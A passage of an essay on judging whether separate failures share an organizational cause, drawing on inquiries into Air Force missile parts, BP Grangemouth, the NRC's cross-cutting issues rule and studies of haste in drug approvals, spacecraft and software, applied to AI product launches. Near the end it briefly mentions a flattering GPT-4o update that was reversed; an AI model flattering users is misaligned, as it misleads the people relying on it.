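In August 2006, a US military depot in Utah sent Taiwan four classified nose sections for Minuteman III nuclear missiles, mistaking them for helicopter batteries. The sections, which contained no warheads, stayed in Taiwan for about 17 months. When the mistake came to light in March 2008, the Air Force was already under criticism for an unauthorized flight in August 2007 that carried nuclear warheads from a base in North Dakota to one in Louisiana.

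Admiral Kirkland Donald, who led the inquiry into the shipment, concluded that the two incidents were "different in specifics" but had "a common origin". His report, *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (Donald, 2008), traced both to a gradual erosion of nuclear standards and a lack of effective oversight by Air Force leaders. The immediate cause of the shipment was much narrower. Staff had relied entirely on the supply system's procedures for marking and storing classified parts, and had not always followed them.

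Donald's team interviewed staff, watched them work, searched records and acted out the dismantling and shipping of the parts. To check for tampering, it inspected the four returned sections and, as controls, three others that had never left American custody. It had no such control for the organizational question. The team collected information on how the Navy looks after its own nuclear weapon parts, but used it only as background, and Donald explicitly declined to draw conclusions from it.

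The best evidence for Donald's diagnosis was written before either incident, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. Reviews going back to 1998 had warned that the Air Force was losing nuclear expertise, and earlier audits had found some of the same failures in the supply system. On the other hand, many military organizations have probably ignored warnings. Donald also reported that only half of 22 senior commanders had a background in missiles, but did not say whether this was low compared with the Navy or with the Air Force of 1990.

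He also found that Air Force inspectors and commanders dealt with each inspection deficiency separately, without asking what the deficiencies implied together. The US nuclear power regulator, by contrast, has a rule for identifying themes that recur across a plant's inspection findings.

The public heard about the shipment after the unauthorized flight, but Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that it happened a year before the flight, and that many corrections were under way by the time anyone discovered it. The shipment is therefore evidence about the Air Force in 2006, and does not show that the reforms after the flight had failed. Likewise, an old fault in an AI product that users discover only after a scandal should be dated from when it arose.

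Later inquiries can repeat a diagnosis without adding much evidence for it. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management's *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* described a serious erosion of focus, expertise and discipline, but credited this finding to the earlier investigations. The Defense Department had asked the task force to examine nuclear controls and to strengthen the credibility of the US deterrent. FAS, a group of scientists who follow nuclear policy, complained in *The Minot Investigations* that the task force had moved from fixing problems to promoting nuclear weapons. Whether or not that criticism is fair, a finding that an organization has neglected something helps anyone who already wanted to spend more on it.

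### Two weeks at Grangemouth

BP's oil and chemical complex at Grangemouth, Scotland, had three serious incidents between 29 May and 10 June 2000. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes their direct causes in HSE's *Major Incident Investigation Report BP Grangemouth Scotland* (2003):

- **Power failure.** Someone digging a trench had damaged an underground cable. When the cable failed, the nearest circuit breaker did not work because small plastic connectors had disabled it, and much of the site lost electricity.
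- **Burst steam pipe.** Workers closed a drainage device called a steam trap so that they could inspect a pipe, and did not reopen it. Hot water collected in the pipe until a sudden surge of pressure broke it.
- **Refinery fire.** A badly fitted pipe connection from the 1950s cracked while staff were restarting a processing unit, and the leaking fuel caught fire.

These faults have little in common technically, but the power failure led to the other two incidents. It stopped the drainage pumps, so the tunnel around the steam pipe flooded and workers went to inspect it. It also shut down the processing unit, which staff then had to restart. Three accidents in two weeks are less surprising when one led to the other two, and to that extent the timing is not evidence of bad management.

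The regulator nevertheless found common themes in how BP ran the site. BP had set high standards but did not consistently meet them, for organizational and cultural reasons. Managers at both the site and the parent company had been slow to notice and respond to worsening performance. This would explain why one power failure could do so much damage. Each fault had been present before something triggered it, like the latent conditions in James Reason's theory. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, adds that nobody had investigated earlier vibration problems near the broken connection.

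The regulator had been worried about Grangemouth before the incidents, and the site's new director had accepted its concerns in November 1999. Like the early warnings about the Air Force, these concerns cannot be hindsight. But the regulator oversaw about 950 hazardous sites, and its concern about Grangemouth is weaker evidence without knowing how many of the others also worried it. Three of Britain's nine refineries had major accidents within about a year, so serious accidents were not unique to BP.

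Investigators examined each incident separately before looking at the site's management. BP's own audit was so extensive that the regulator decided not to conduct a full one. The regulator treated the close agreement between the two sets of recommendations as important. But BP and the regulator had shared findings throughout, so the agreement is stronger evidence that BP accepted the diagnosis than that the diagnosis was right. The report's summary describes no comparison with a similar site that had avoided such incidents.

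### Four inquiries, four shared causes

| Inquiry | Shared cause | Level | Successes used as control cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mars missions** | Too little experienced supervision; also too little money for Mars '98 | JPL, NASA headquarters and Lockheed Martin | Three missions |
| **Navy ships** | Risk that built up as commanders met growing demand | Fleet headquarters as well as the ships | No chapter on them |
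| **Missile parts** | Eroded standards and weak oversight | Air Force leadership | None; Navy information as background only |
| **Grangemouth** | Slow response to deteriorating performance | Site and parent company | None in the summary |

All four inquiries found a shared cause and placed at least part of it near the top of the organization. American health agencies, however, confirmed few of the cancer clusters they investigated. Perhaps failures within one organization are more likely to share a cause than cancers on one street. But health agencies can count cases and find no excess, while an inquiry into management can nearly always find something to criticize. Famous inquiries are also a biased sample, because an inquiry that put the failures down to chance would attract little attention.

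The causes at the top are also the vaguest. Almost any failure in a large organization is consistent with weak oversight by its leaders. The finding that Mars '98 was underfunded by at least 30% is more persuasive because it could have turned out to be false. If Mars '98 had cost twice as much as Pathfinder, the team would have had to look for another explanation.

### What outsiders lack and what they can copy

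People who study AI companies from outside have almost none of the access these investigators had. The Mars team could question anyone from engineers to senior managers, and it had itemized budgets for failed and successful projects. JPL had overtime records and could establish that a test used the wrong wiring. Donald's team could watch people work at the depot. No outsider knows how many people tested Gemini's image generator, what the tests cost or which tests Google dropped.

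The missing budgets matter most. Before the losses, an outsider could have praised Mars '98 for developing two spacecraft for the price of one. The same figures looked like a warning only when compared with what Pathfinder had spent. A short testing period at an AI company is just as ambiguous, because the public rarely learns what a successful launch required.

Outsiders can still look for comparable successes. They should list a company's launches from a fixed period before checking which ones went wrong, then pair each failure with a similar product that caused no scandal. They can compare the pairs on facts that were public at the time, such as how many people got access on the first day, how long a trial lasted and whether a rival had just launched something similar.

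Even a rough comparison can eliminate some explanations. AI Overviews had a long public trial, so the lack of a trial cannot explain why it advised people to eat rocks. Google resumed generating images of people in August 2024, after a six-month delay and with fewer users at first. If that release caused no comparable trouble, it might serve as a counterpart to Deep Space 1. But Google had also changed the model and its tests, so a better result would not show that the extra time made the difference.

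The other inquiries suggest easier checks. One is to ask whether an earlier failure helped cause a later one, as at Grangemouth and with Google's persistent glue advice. Another is to order the failures by when the faults arose, since the public may discover them in a different order. Warnings that predate the first failure, like those about Bard, deserve extra weight.

None of this would show whether managers gave one team less time or fewer testers than another. A company could show this without publishing its internal messages by disclosing how much time and how many testers each team had for a few launches, good and bad, chosen by someone else.

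## A regulator's rule for reading clusters, and how it performed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets in advance how many inspection findings at a nuclear plant must share a contributing factor before its staff treat them as a sign of a wider weakness. In the inquiries into lost spacecraft and colliding ships, by contrast, investigators decided what to compare after they knew the outcome. The NRC has used versions of its rule since 2006 and has reviewed it several times, so there is some evidence of how well it works.

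The rule grew out of the 2002 discovery of serious damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant. Investigators concluded that a weak safety culture was the root cause. In 2004 the NRC's commissioners rejected a proposal for routine inspections of safety culture and told the staff to make better use of what inspectors already recorded.

### From a finding to an issue

The version in force for 2025, the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* of October 2024, works as follows:

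1. An inspector records a finding, which is a lapse by the plant's operator that is more than minor. The NRC grades its significance as green (very low), white, yellow or red. Nearly all findings are green.
2. The inspector assigns the finding a "cross-cutting aspect", the factor that contributed most to the lapse. There are 14 aspects in the area of human performance, six in problem identification and resolution, and three that concern whether employees feel free to raise safety concerns.
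3. Twice a year, the NRC's regional office counts each site's findings over the previous 12 months. Six findings with the same aspect make a cross-cutting theme. So do 20 findings in human performance or 12 in problem identification and resolution, whatever their aspects.
4. The region reports the theme in a letter to the operator. If the same theme is present at the third consecutive assessment, it normally becomes a cross-cutting issue. The NRC then follows up with inspections and may ask the operator to assess its safety culture.

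The rule is stricter when employees fear retaliation. A single finding can establish a theme if it affected more than one person, though the theme normally becomes an issue only at the fourth assessment.

Six findings that share an aspect should also come from more than one of the seven areas of plant safety, which include emergency preparedness and security. (The NRC makes an exception for the safety systems that inspectors examine most.) The NRC therefore deliberately looks for unlike failures with a shared contributing factor, as critics of Google do. But the NRC's *Cross-Cutting Issues Program Effectiveness Review Team Charter* (2019) explains that the agency draws conclusions about safety culture only from assessments by qualified staff, not from the counts.

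### How often luck would make a theme

Suppose a site has 20 findings in a year, and each is equally likely to receive any of the 20 aspects in the two main areas. The chance that one particular aspect receives six or more findings is about 0.033%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 0.7%. A theme at this site would be good evidence that the cluster wasn't due to luck alone.

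However, inspectors do not use the aspects equally. If they choose one aspect for 15% of all findings, a site with 20 findings will have six or more with that aspect about 7% of the time, even if nothing is unusual about the plant. Among 65 such sites, four or five would have this theme at any one assessment. Assuming equal use therefore makes the theme seem much stronger evidence than it is.

The example is fairly realistic. The NRC's *Working Group Recommendations to Revise the Substantive Cross-Cutting Issue Process* (2014) tabulates findings from about 65 sites over five years. The average site had about 11.5 findings a year in the two main areas. The most common aspect, poor evaluation of problems, accounted for 13% of these findings, and six aspects accounted for about 60%. In a typical year, each of the other aspects came up at fewer than half of the sites.

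How the NRC divides the categories matters just as much. If it split the aspect with a 15% share into three equal ones, the chance that at least one of them reached six would be about 0.1%, compared with 7% for the undivided aspect. The NRC's files on a 2006 draft of the rule include slides criticizing this kind of ambiguity, with an example in which a single category, about how well an operator identifies problems, could contain two themes or five.

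Requiring three consecutive assessments rules out luck more effectively than the threshold of six findings does. Assessments are six months apart and each covers 12 months, so the first and second overlap by six months, but the first and third share no findings. For the aspect with a 15% share, the chance of reaching six in both of those years is 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%. The disadvantage is that a plant can have a real weakness for two years before the NRC opens an issue.

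The working group's figures also indicate that plants differed by more than chance would explain. Sites averaged 1.49 findings a year in the aspect for poor evaluation of problems. If every site had the same underlying rate, a Poisson distribution would put 0.4% of yearly site totals at six or above, but about 3% were that high. The excess might reflect worse management at some plants, but it might also reflect more reactors at a site, more hours of inspection, or inspectors who favor one category.

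### The lower threshold and the 2014 review

Until 2015, four findings with the same aspect were enough for a theme. The theme became an issue when the region had concerns about how the operator was handling it. At the site with 20 findings spread evenly over 20 aspects, a theme would appear by chance about 29% of the time under this threshold, compared with 0.7% under the later one.

Operators complained that four minor findings in a year were not a sign of trouble. An independent assessment that the NRC published in February 2014 also recommended thoroughly re-examining the rule. According to the working group's summary of the agency's own review that April, the staff could not say definitively whether the process was effective, and it used a lot of resources without an apparent matching gain in safety. The staff also concluded that the issues were not a leading indicator of declining performance,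 because plants had moved to a worse performance category 86 times without such an issue being opened. In ten of these cases, the region had identified a theme but decided not to open an issue.

The figure of 86 shows that the rule missed many declines, but not that the issues were uninformative, since plants with issues might still have declined more often than plants without them. However, *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) reports that the 2014 review found no correlation between having an issue and a plant's performance category. Some plants also had several issues over several assessments without taking any meaningful action.

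The working group also found that once the NRC had told an operator that its findings shared a theme, the operator felt compelled to find and fix a common cause "even if there is no common cause". Otherwise it could not satisfy the regulator and close the matter. An operator's report that it had found the common cause was therefore poor evidence that one existed. The working group recommended letting operators analyze a theme and conclude that the findings were unrelated.

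### Higher thresholds and fewer findings

| Version | Findings with one aspect | Findings in one area | When a theme becomes an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2006 to 2015** | 4 | No limit | When the region has concerns about the operator's response |
| **2015 to May 2026** | 6 | 20 in human performance, 12 in problem resolution | Third consecutive assessment |
| **Since May 2026** | No longer counted | 20 in human performance, 12 in problem resolution | Third consecutive assessment |

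In 2015 the NRC added thresholds of 20 and 12 total findings because, without them, a plant could have had 70 findings in human performance, five for each of the 14 aspects, and still not have had a theme. The working group chose thresholds that only about 3% of yearly totals had reached.

After that, the rule rarely led to an issue. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) counted 18 themes since 2015, 12 from area totals and six from single aspects. Two issues followed. The first, at the Watts Bar plant in 2018, was about employees' freedom to raise concerns, and the second was about human performance. The old threshold of four would have produced 89 themes.

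The number of green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020. Plants may have improved, but McKenna attributes the fall mainly to a change in how the NRC screened findings, and reports that the staff could not readily explain it by better performance or culture. A site that once had 20 findings a year would have had about five after such a fall, so no aspect could have reached the threshold of six. The NRC had kept that threshold while changing what it counted. A company that compares AI incidents from year to year could make the same mistake if it has changed what employees must report.

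In May 2026, the NRC stopped using aspects in this rule, and inspectors now label findings only by area. Gavrilas had recommended the change because one event often has several contributing factors, so choosing among 23 aspects was subjective. The choice also took more time when a plant was close to the threshold. The NRC's commissioners approved the recommendation, and one wrote in a published vote that earlier reviews had shown the program was not producing the intended results.

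Gavrilas also argued that area totals were a stronger sign of a cultural problem because they had triggered themes twice as often. But a measure that triggers themes more often is not necessarily more accurate. To judge accuracy, one would need to know how many plants with each kind of theme later declined.

The new rule is simpler and probably more consistent, but it reveals less about causes because it is closer to counting failures than to looking for a pattern in them. One plant's twenty lapses in human performance might all come from workers who ignored procedures, while another's twenty might come from 14 different weaknesses. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), both plants have the same theme. The rule also no longer requires findings to come from more than one area of plant safety.

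The NRC also changed how it combines more serious findings. Three white findings in one area of plant safety used to move a plant to a worse category, but no longer do. Gavrilas pointed out that no plant had moved for this reason since 2015, and argued that each white finding should receive attention in proportion to its own risk. McKenna had thought that several such findings at one plant could indicate a deeper cultural problem. This is much the same disagreement as the one about whether Google's three failures mean more together than separately.

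### What the 2023 review found

McKenna's review used data from 2007 to 2021. The NRC sorts plants into columns, from Column 1 (fewest problems) to Column 5 (not allowed to operate). The reviewers judged the NRC's oversight of safety culture highly effective in Column 4, mostly effective in Column 3 and only partially effective in Columns 1 and 2, where it was useful for identifying weaknesses but less so for persuading operators to act before performance got worse.

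The reviewers compared Column 1 plants that had many cross-cutting findings with those that had few:

| Findings in the year | Moved to a worse column the next year |
|---|---|
| **14 or more in human performance** | 42% |
| **Fewer than 14 in human performance** | 18% |
| **6 or more in problem identification and resolution** | 43% |
| **Fewer than 6 in problem identification and resolution** | 17% |

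At first sight, this contradicts the 2014 review. But the 2014 review tested the rule's official issues, and this comparison uses the raw counts, with cutoffs well below the 20 and 12 that make a theme. (Gavrilas cites the result as if it concerned plants that had reached the theme thresholds.)

An informative count can also miss most declines. Suppose ten of 100 plants have a high count in human performance, roughly the share in McKenna's data. About four of those ten will move to a worse column the next year, as will about 16 of the other 90, so the high counts would give warning of only four of the 20 declines. The likelihood ratio for a high count is about 3, which is enough to justify a closer look at a plant but not a conclusion about its management.

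Some of the association may come from differences in how closely inspectors examine plants. The same agency records both the minor findings and the more serious ones that move a plant to a worse column, so a plant that receives more scrutiny could have more of both, even if it is no less safe.

The process failed in different ways in the case studies. Two plants had cross-cutting issues in 2008 and entered Column 3. Inspectors accepted the operators' own analyses and chose not to assess the culture independently. Both plants were back in Column 3 in 2010, and by 2011 one was in Column 4 and the other was under a special process for plants that have shut down with serious problems. The rule had picked out the right plants, but the follow-up was too weak. At Browns Ferry, the NRC used every option the rule allowed but could not bring about lasting improvement. At Pilgrim, the region found two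 themes but decided that neither justified a cross-cutting issue, and the plant later reached Column 4.

Direct assessments of safety culture have a better record. After 2006, NRC teams assessed five badly performing plants and found several cultural weaknesses at each that had contributed to its decline. None of the five returned to Column 3 or 4, but five is a small number, and two of them, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, closed permanently within a few years. The assessors also knew the plants were troubled, so hindsight may have made weaknesses easier to find. Plants at their worst tend to improve even without such an assessment, especially when their operators are spending heavily on repairs.

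The reviewers did include two less troubled plants, which entered Column 3 in 2010 and 2012 without earlier signs of a poor culture. Inspectors accepted the operators' analyses, and neither plant went beyond Column 2 in the ten years after it recovered. A plant can evidently have a serious problem without a lasting cultural one, so a full assessment is not always necessary.

### A survey of workers at 63 sites

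Counts of inspection findings measure culture indirectly. Morrow, Koves and Barnes surveyed workers directly for *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014). In the summer of 2010, they invited 6,333 people and obtained 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the responses to 60 items at each site and compared the averages with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and 2011.

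A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Negative values here mean sites with better culture scores had fewer problems. Asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| All findings with a cross-cutting aspect | −0.39* | −0.20 |
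| Findings in human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings in problem identification and resolution | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Cross-cutting issues | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| NRC performance column | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of human errors | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Rate of industrial accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

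Thirteen of the 22 correlations are significant, and all 13 are negative. If culture and performance were unrelated, only about one would be significant by chance, although the measures overlap and so are not 22 independent tests. The significant correlations range from −0.26 to −0.45, so culture scores account for about 7% to 20% of the variation in each of those measures.

This relationship is real but weak. With a correlation of −0.3 and bell-shaped distributions, about 60% of the plants in the worse half for culture would also be in the worse half for performance. Poor performance alone therefore would not justify much confidence that a plant's culture was poor.

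The direction of causation is also unclear, because workers may have rated their plant's culture lower after it had several emergency shutdowns. This objection is weaker for the 2011 results, which came after the survey, but a plant that performs badly one year may well do so the next. Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey cannot establish causation. An AI company could still run such a survey before any failure, so that hindsight would not affect the answers.

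### Whether successful corrections hide the rule's value

Defenders of the NRC's rule can reply that its successes go unrecorded. If an operator sees findings accumulating under one aspect and fixes the weakness, the plant never has an issue and never declines. A review of declines that followed issues will therefore include only the cases where the warning did not work. The 2014 staff review and McKenna both accept that nobody can measure how many problems the rule prevented.

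This defense has some support. At one plant, the NRC asked the operator to investigate whether employees in the radiation protection department were afraid to raise concerns. They were, and the operator corrected the problem before the department's performance declined. But that case involved a request about a specific department, not a count of findings.

Gavrilas reports more broadly that half of the 89 themes under the old threshold would have lasted for only one assessment, and that only two operators had the same theme for more than two assessments in a row. The staff concluded that operators were correcting themselves without the NRC needing to open an issue. But a count that was high by chance would usually fall at the next assessment, whatever the operator did. The same objection applies to one of the NRC's suggested criteria for closing an issue, that the plant has fewer findings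 than when the issue was opened.

The defense also becomes impossible to refute if its supporters treat a plant with no issue as proof that the rule deterred problems and a plant with an issue as proof that the rule detected one. Researchers could test the defense fairly by comparing plants that had three findings under one aspect, just below the old threshold, with plants that had four. The two groups were probably much alike, but only plants with four findings could receive a warning, so those plants should have done better afterwards if warnings helped. The comparison would be imperfect, because inspectors and operators took more care over labels near the threshold, and some borderline plants may have avoided a fourth finding by arguing about it.

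### What an AI regulator or company could copy

The most useful part of the NRC's system is that inspectors record minor lapses continuously, before anyone knows whether a serious failure will follow. Google's three public failures of 2024 would not reach any of the NRC's thresholds. A company could record far more by logging every lapse its reviewers find at each launch, such as a missing category of test or a warning that nobody answered. It should include launches that go well. If the same lapse kept appearing in image, search and chatbot launches, the company would have evidence of a common weakness, and that evidence would not depend on which failures the press reported.

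The NRC could set its limits of 20 and 12 from about 325 yearly totals at broadly similar plants. Ten large AI developers would need more than 30 years to produce that many yearly totals. A regulator could instead count by product team or launch, although an image generator and a search engine are much less alike than two nuclear plants. The NRC also keeps at least two resident inspectors at each site. An AI regulator that applied a similar rule to news stories could not expect evidence of the same quality.

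It should also set a separate threshold for each category, based on how often the category normally appears. Suppose reviewers record "the tests did not cover this case" for 60% of all AI failures. Among ten failures at an ordinary company, six or more would have this label about 63% of the time. A rarer label would need a lower threshold.

Thresholds also need to be rates, such as lapses per launch reviewed, and the regulator should reset them whenever it changes what counts as a lapse. The NRC may soon face this problem again, because *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed changes to both the inspections and the screening of findings. Either change could alter what a total of 20 means.

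Once a company crosses a threshold, an independent assessor should interview its staff and read its launch records. This need not take long. McKenna estimates that a regular safety-culture assessment at a nuclear plant would take 60 to 80 inspection hours. The assessor should be free to report that the lapses have no common cause, and the company should not have to invent one to end the inquiry.

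## Whether haste causes failures

The effects of release pressure are easier to test than those of safety culture. A nuclear plant has roughly one safety culture at a time, and that culture changes slowly, so researchers have to compare whole plants that also differ in age, design and staff. But two projects in one organization can have the same managers and habits and different deadlines, and the deadlines are on record before anyone knows how the projects will turn out. Sometimes something unrelated to the quality of the work sets the deadline, such as a planet's orbit or a public holiday.

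Researchers have used such differences to study drug approvals, spacecraft and structural biology. Most of their results suggest that haste does harm, although other researchers have challenged the drug and spacecraft findings. Research on software seems at first to show the opposite.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. A law passed that year let it collect fees from drug companies, and in return it promised to decide on 90% of applications by a fixed time. It had 12 months for most drugs, later cut to 10, and six months for urgent ones. Once a deadline has passed, the agency has less reason to hurry, because that drug can no longer count toward its target.

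Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. They initially reported such problems for 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

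The FDA then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed "a whole bunch". In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before their deadlines had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

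Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but the difference depends on a few cases. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 12% and 6%, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The dispute over how a few drugs were classified therefore mattered to the result.

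Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, extended the research to a longer period. They first checked whether the deadlines had changed the FDA's behavior. For urgent drugs still under review, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before 1992, approvals did not surge in the sixth month. When the limit for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the surge in their approvals moved too, so the deadlines almost certainly caused it.

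They then examined 337 drugs. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, after adjusting for the disease, the year, the company's experience and whether the drug was urgent. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the agency had too little time at the end to discuss a drug's risks and how to communicate them to doctors.

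Difficult drugs might be more dangerous and also take longer to review, so that they reach the deadline more often. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by comparing near-deadline drugs with drugs at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and the result held. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the study had omitted obvious alternative explanations and that its data still contained clear errors. Using their own data and controls, they found that the effect was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had responded to the 2008 study, so both sides were defending earlier positions.

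In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths, and the most rushed approvals had the most. About 20% of approvals came in the December surges, according to the 2020 working paper. It is hard to see why dangerous drugs would become ready just before a holiday. Regulators might still leave awkward cases until the end of the year, so the drugs approved in surges may differ from others in ways besides haste. Even so, the study makes the general claim that haste causes failures more plausible than the disputed American data could alone.

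### Spacecraft built quickly

In May 2000, a few months after NASA lost its Mars missions, David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation asked when a space mission becomes too fast and too cheap. He ranked more than 40 American spacecraft launched in the 1990s against one another on 21 characteristics, such as mass, power and data rate, and averaged each spacecraft's ranks to get a complexity score from 0 to 1.

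Bearden plotted complexity against development time and against cost, and fitted a curve to each plot. The curve for development time was months = 20.4 × e^(1.24 × complexity), which gives about 38 months for a spacecraft with a complexity of 0.5 and about 62 months for one with 0.9. A point far below this curve represents a team that worked unusually fast for the complexity of its spacecraft. *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends* (Bitten, 2008), a later presentation from the same company, describes a "no-fly zone" where a mission has too little time or money for its complexity.

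The idea is appealing because it measures haste relative to the task, and three years may be plenty for one spacecraft but far too little for another. But Smart, Fryer and Born (2001), in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, could not reproduce the results with data from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Complexity accounted for 46% of the variation in development time in Bearden's study but 7% in theirs, although their sample had only two fewer missions and they used 14 characteristics instead of 21. About half of the failed missions had below-average time or money for their complexity, roughly what we would expect if neither mattered.

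Smart and colleagues also objected that half the missions were not NASA's, and that some were tiny satellites designed to last hours or days. Mixing small, cheap satellites with large, expensive ones can produce a strong overall correlation even if there is none within either group. The outcomes were also debatable. The data behind their slides list Mars Global Surveyor as impaired, while NASA's Mars team counted it as a success.

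Their own model has problems too. It used six predictors, including cost and schedule, to estimate each mission's chance of success, and it appeared to separate successes from failures very well. But only six of the 55 missions in their results had failed. A model with as many predictors as failures can fit past missions closely by chance and still predict new ones badly. Goddard also had a reason to welcome the result, because it had flown small missions under the policy that Bearden's study criticized.

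Later data produced a tighter curve, with complexity accounting for 72% of the variation in development time. This confirms that complicated spacecraft take longer to build, but it doesn't show that teams who finish sooner than the curve predicts are more likely to fail.

Launch windows offer a better test, because the planets set them and managers cannot extend them. Bitten compared missions to other planets, which have short windows, with missions that orbit the Earth and can usually wait:

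| | Planetary | Earth-orbiting |
|---|---|---|
| **Missions** | 10 | 56 |
| **Average schedule overrun** | 3.9% | 38.3% |
| **Successful** | 30% | 84% |
| **Partly successful** | 40% | 7% |
| **Catastrophic failure** | 30% | 9% |

The teams that could not postpone their dates had far worse results, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. But planetary missions are also harder. In a related set of NASA missions, they had an average complexity of 82%, compared with 60% for Earth-orbiting ones. The failed and impaired missions averaged 93%, and the successful ones 58%. Difficulty, rather than deadlines, could therefore explain much of the gap. The sample probably also includes the Mars missions lost in 1999, in which case it is not independent of the inquiry into them.

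NASA's next Mars project suggests that money can partly compensate for a short schedule. The Mars Exploration Rovers (MER) had 33 months of development, which looked inadequate for their complexity. NASA added staff early, ran double and triple shifts, and built extra equipment for testing, while the cost grew from $299 million to $420 million. The Space Review quotes Bearden as saying before the landings, "MER is very fast, but we think NASA funded it adequately." Both rovers landed safely in 2004 and far outlasted their planned 90 days. One project is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to measure release pressure in days alone, since a week of testing by 200 people may be more thorough than a month by ten.

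### Races between biologists

A rival can create pressure even without a deadline. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who want to be the first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of quality. One measure, which researchers cannot manipulate, is resolution, or how fine a detail the experimental data reveal.

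Hill and Stein used facts known before a project began, such as how many papers already existed about a protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They called this prediction the project's potential. Compared with projects at the 10th percentile of potential, those at the 90th were 60% more likely to involve a race, finished more than two months sooner, and scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical project at the 90th percentile would score lower than about three-quarters of those at the 10th.

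Important proteins might be harder to study. Controlling for the difficulty of each structure barely changed the result, but such controls are never complete, so Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups cared less about priority, and only about 20% of their structures appeared in journals, compared with more than 80% of the others. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have fallen just as steeply with potential in these groups as in the others, but it fell less steeply.

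They also surveyed scientists in several fields about projects, randomly varying how much competition the scientists believed they faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is the most direct evidence that rivalry reduces checking, although people may not act in a laboratory as they say they would in a survey.

The government-funded groups may also have had different equipment or skills. A blurry protein structure is a much milder problem than a dangerous drug or a lost spacecraft. Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run new experiments at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein put the total cost of these repairs since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

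In their study, the most valuable projects attracted the most rivals and therefore got the least care. If AI companies behave the same way, they will rush the products they expect to be most popular, which also have the greatest exposure. Both haste and exposure would lead to more public failures, so a study of AI launches would have to separate their effects.

### Software released every six weeks

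Many software engineers would dispute that speed is dangerous. In 2011 Mozilla went from releasing a major version of its Firefox web browser about once a year to releasing one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh et al., 2012) compared versions from before and after the change. Users did not find significantly more bugs after each release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the newer versions tended to crash sooner after people started them.

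*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä et al., 2015) found that Mozilla's testers ran a narrower set of tests on each rapid release and concentrated on the riskiest features. This is reasonable when most of the browser has not changed since the last version.

DORA, a Google research program that surveys software teams, has repeatedly found that teams that deploy often don't have less stable software than teams that deploy rarely, and that the best teams do well on both frequency and stability. But the teams report their own results, and causation could run the other way, since a team with reliable software and good automatic tests can release often with less risk.

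Measuring failures as a share of releases also favors frequent releases. Suppose a team makes 100 changes and each has a 1% chance of causing a serious fault. If the team releases them one at a time, about 1% of its releases will fail. If it puts all 100 into one release, that release has a 63% chance of containing at least one fault. The team looks far more stable in the first case, but the expected number of faults is the same in both.

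Small releases let engineers tell which change caused a fault and reverse it quickly. Releasing often in this way is different from the speed that critics of AI companies have in mind. A team that releases every week can hold a doubtful change until the following week with little disruption, while a team with one large launch on an announced date has to choose between an embarrassing delay and cutting its tests. If something goes wrong with the large launch, the team also has many new parts to investigate.

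AI products can fall into either group. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was one of a series of updates, and the company quickly reversed it. The public launch of AI Overviews was closer to the other group. But reversing an update quickly helps only if the company notices the fault, and it cannot undo the effects of dangerous advice that somebody has already followed.

The software research is therefore good evidence that short release intervals are not harmful in themselves, but it offers little evidence about launches where a company cuts testing short to meet a date.

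### A study of AI launches

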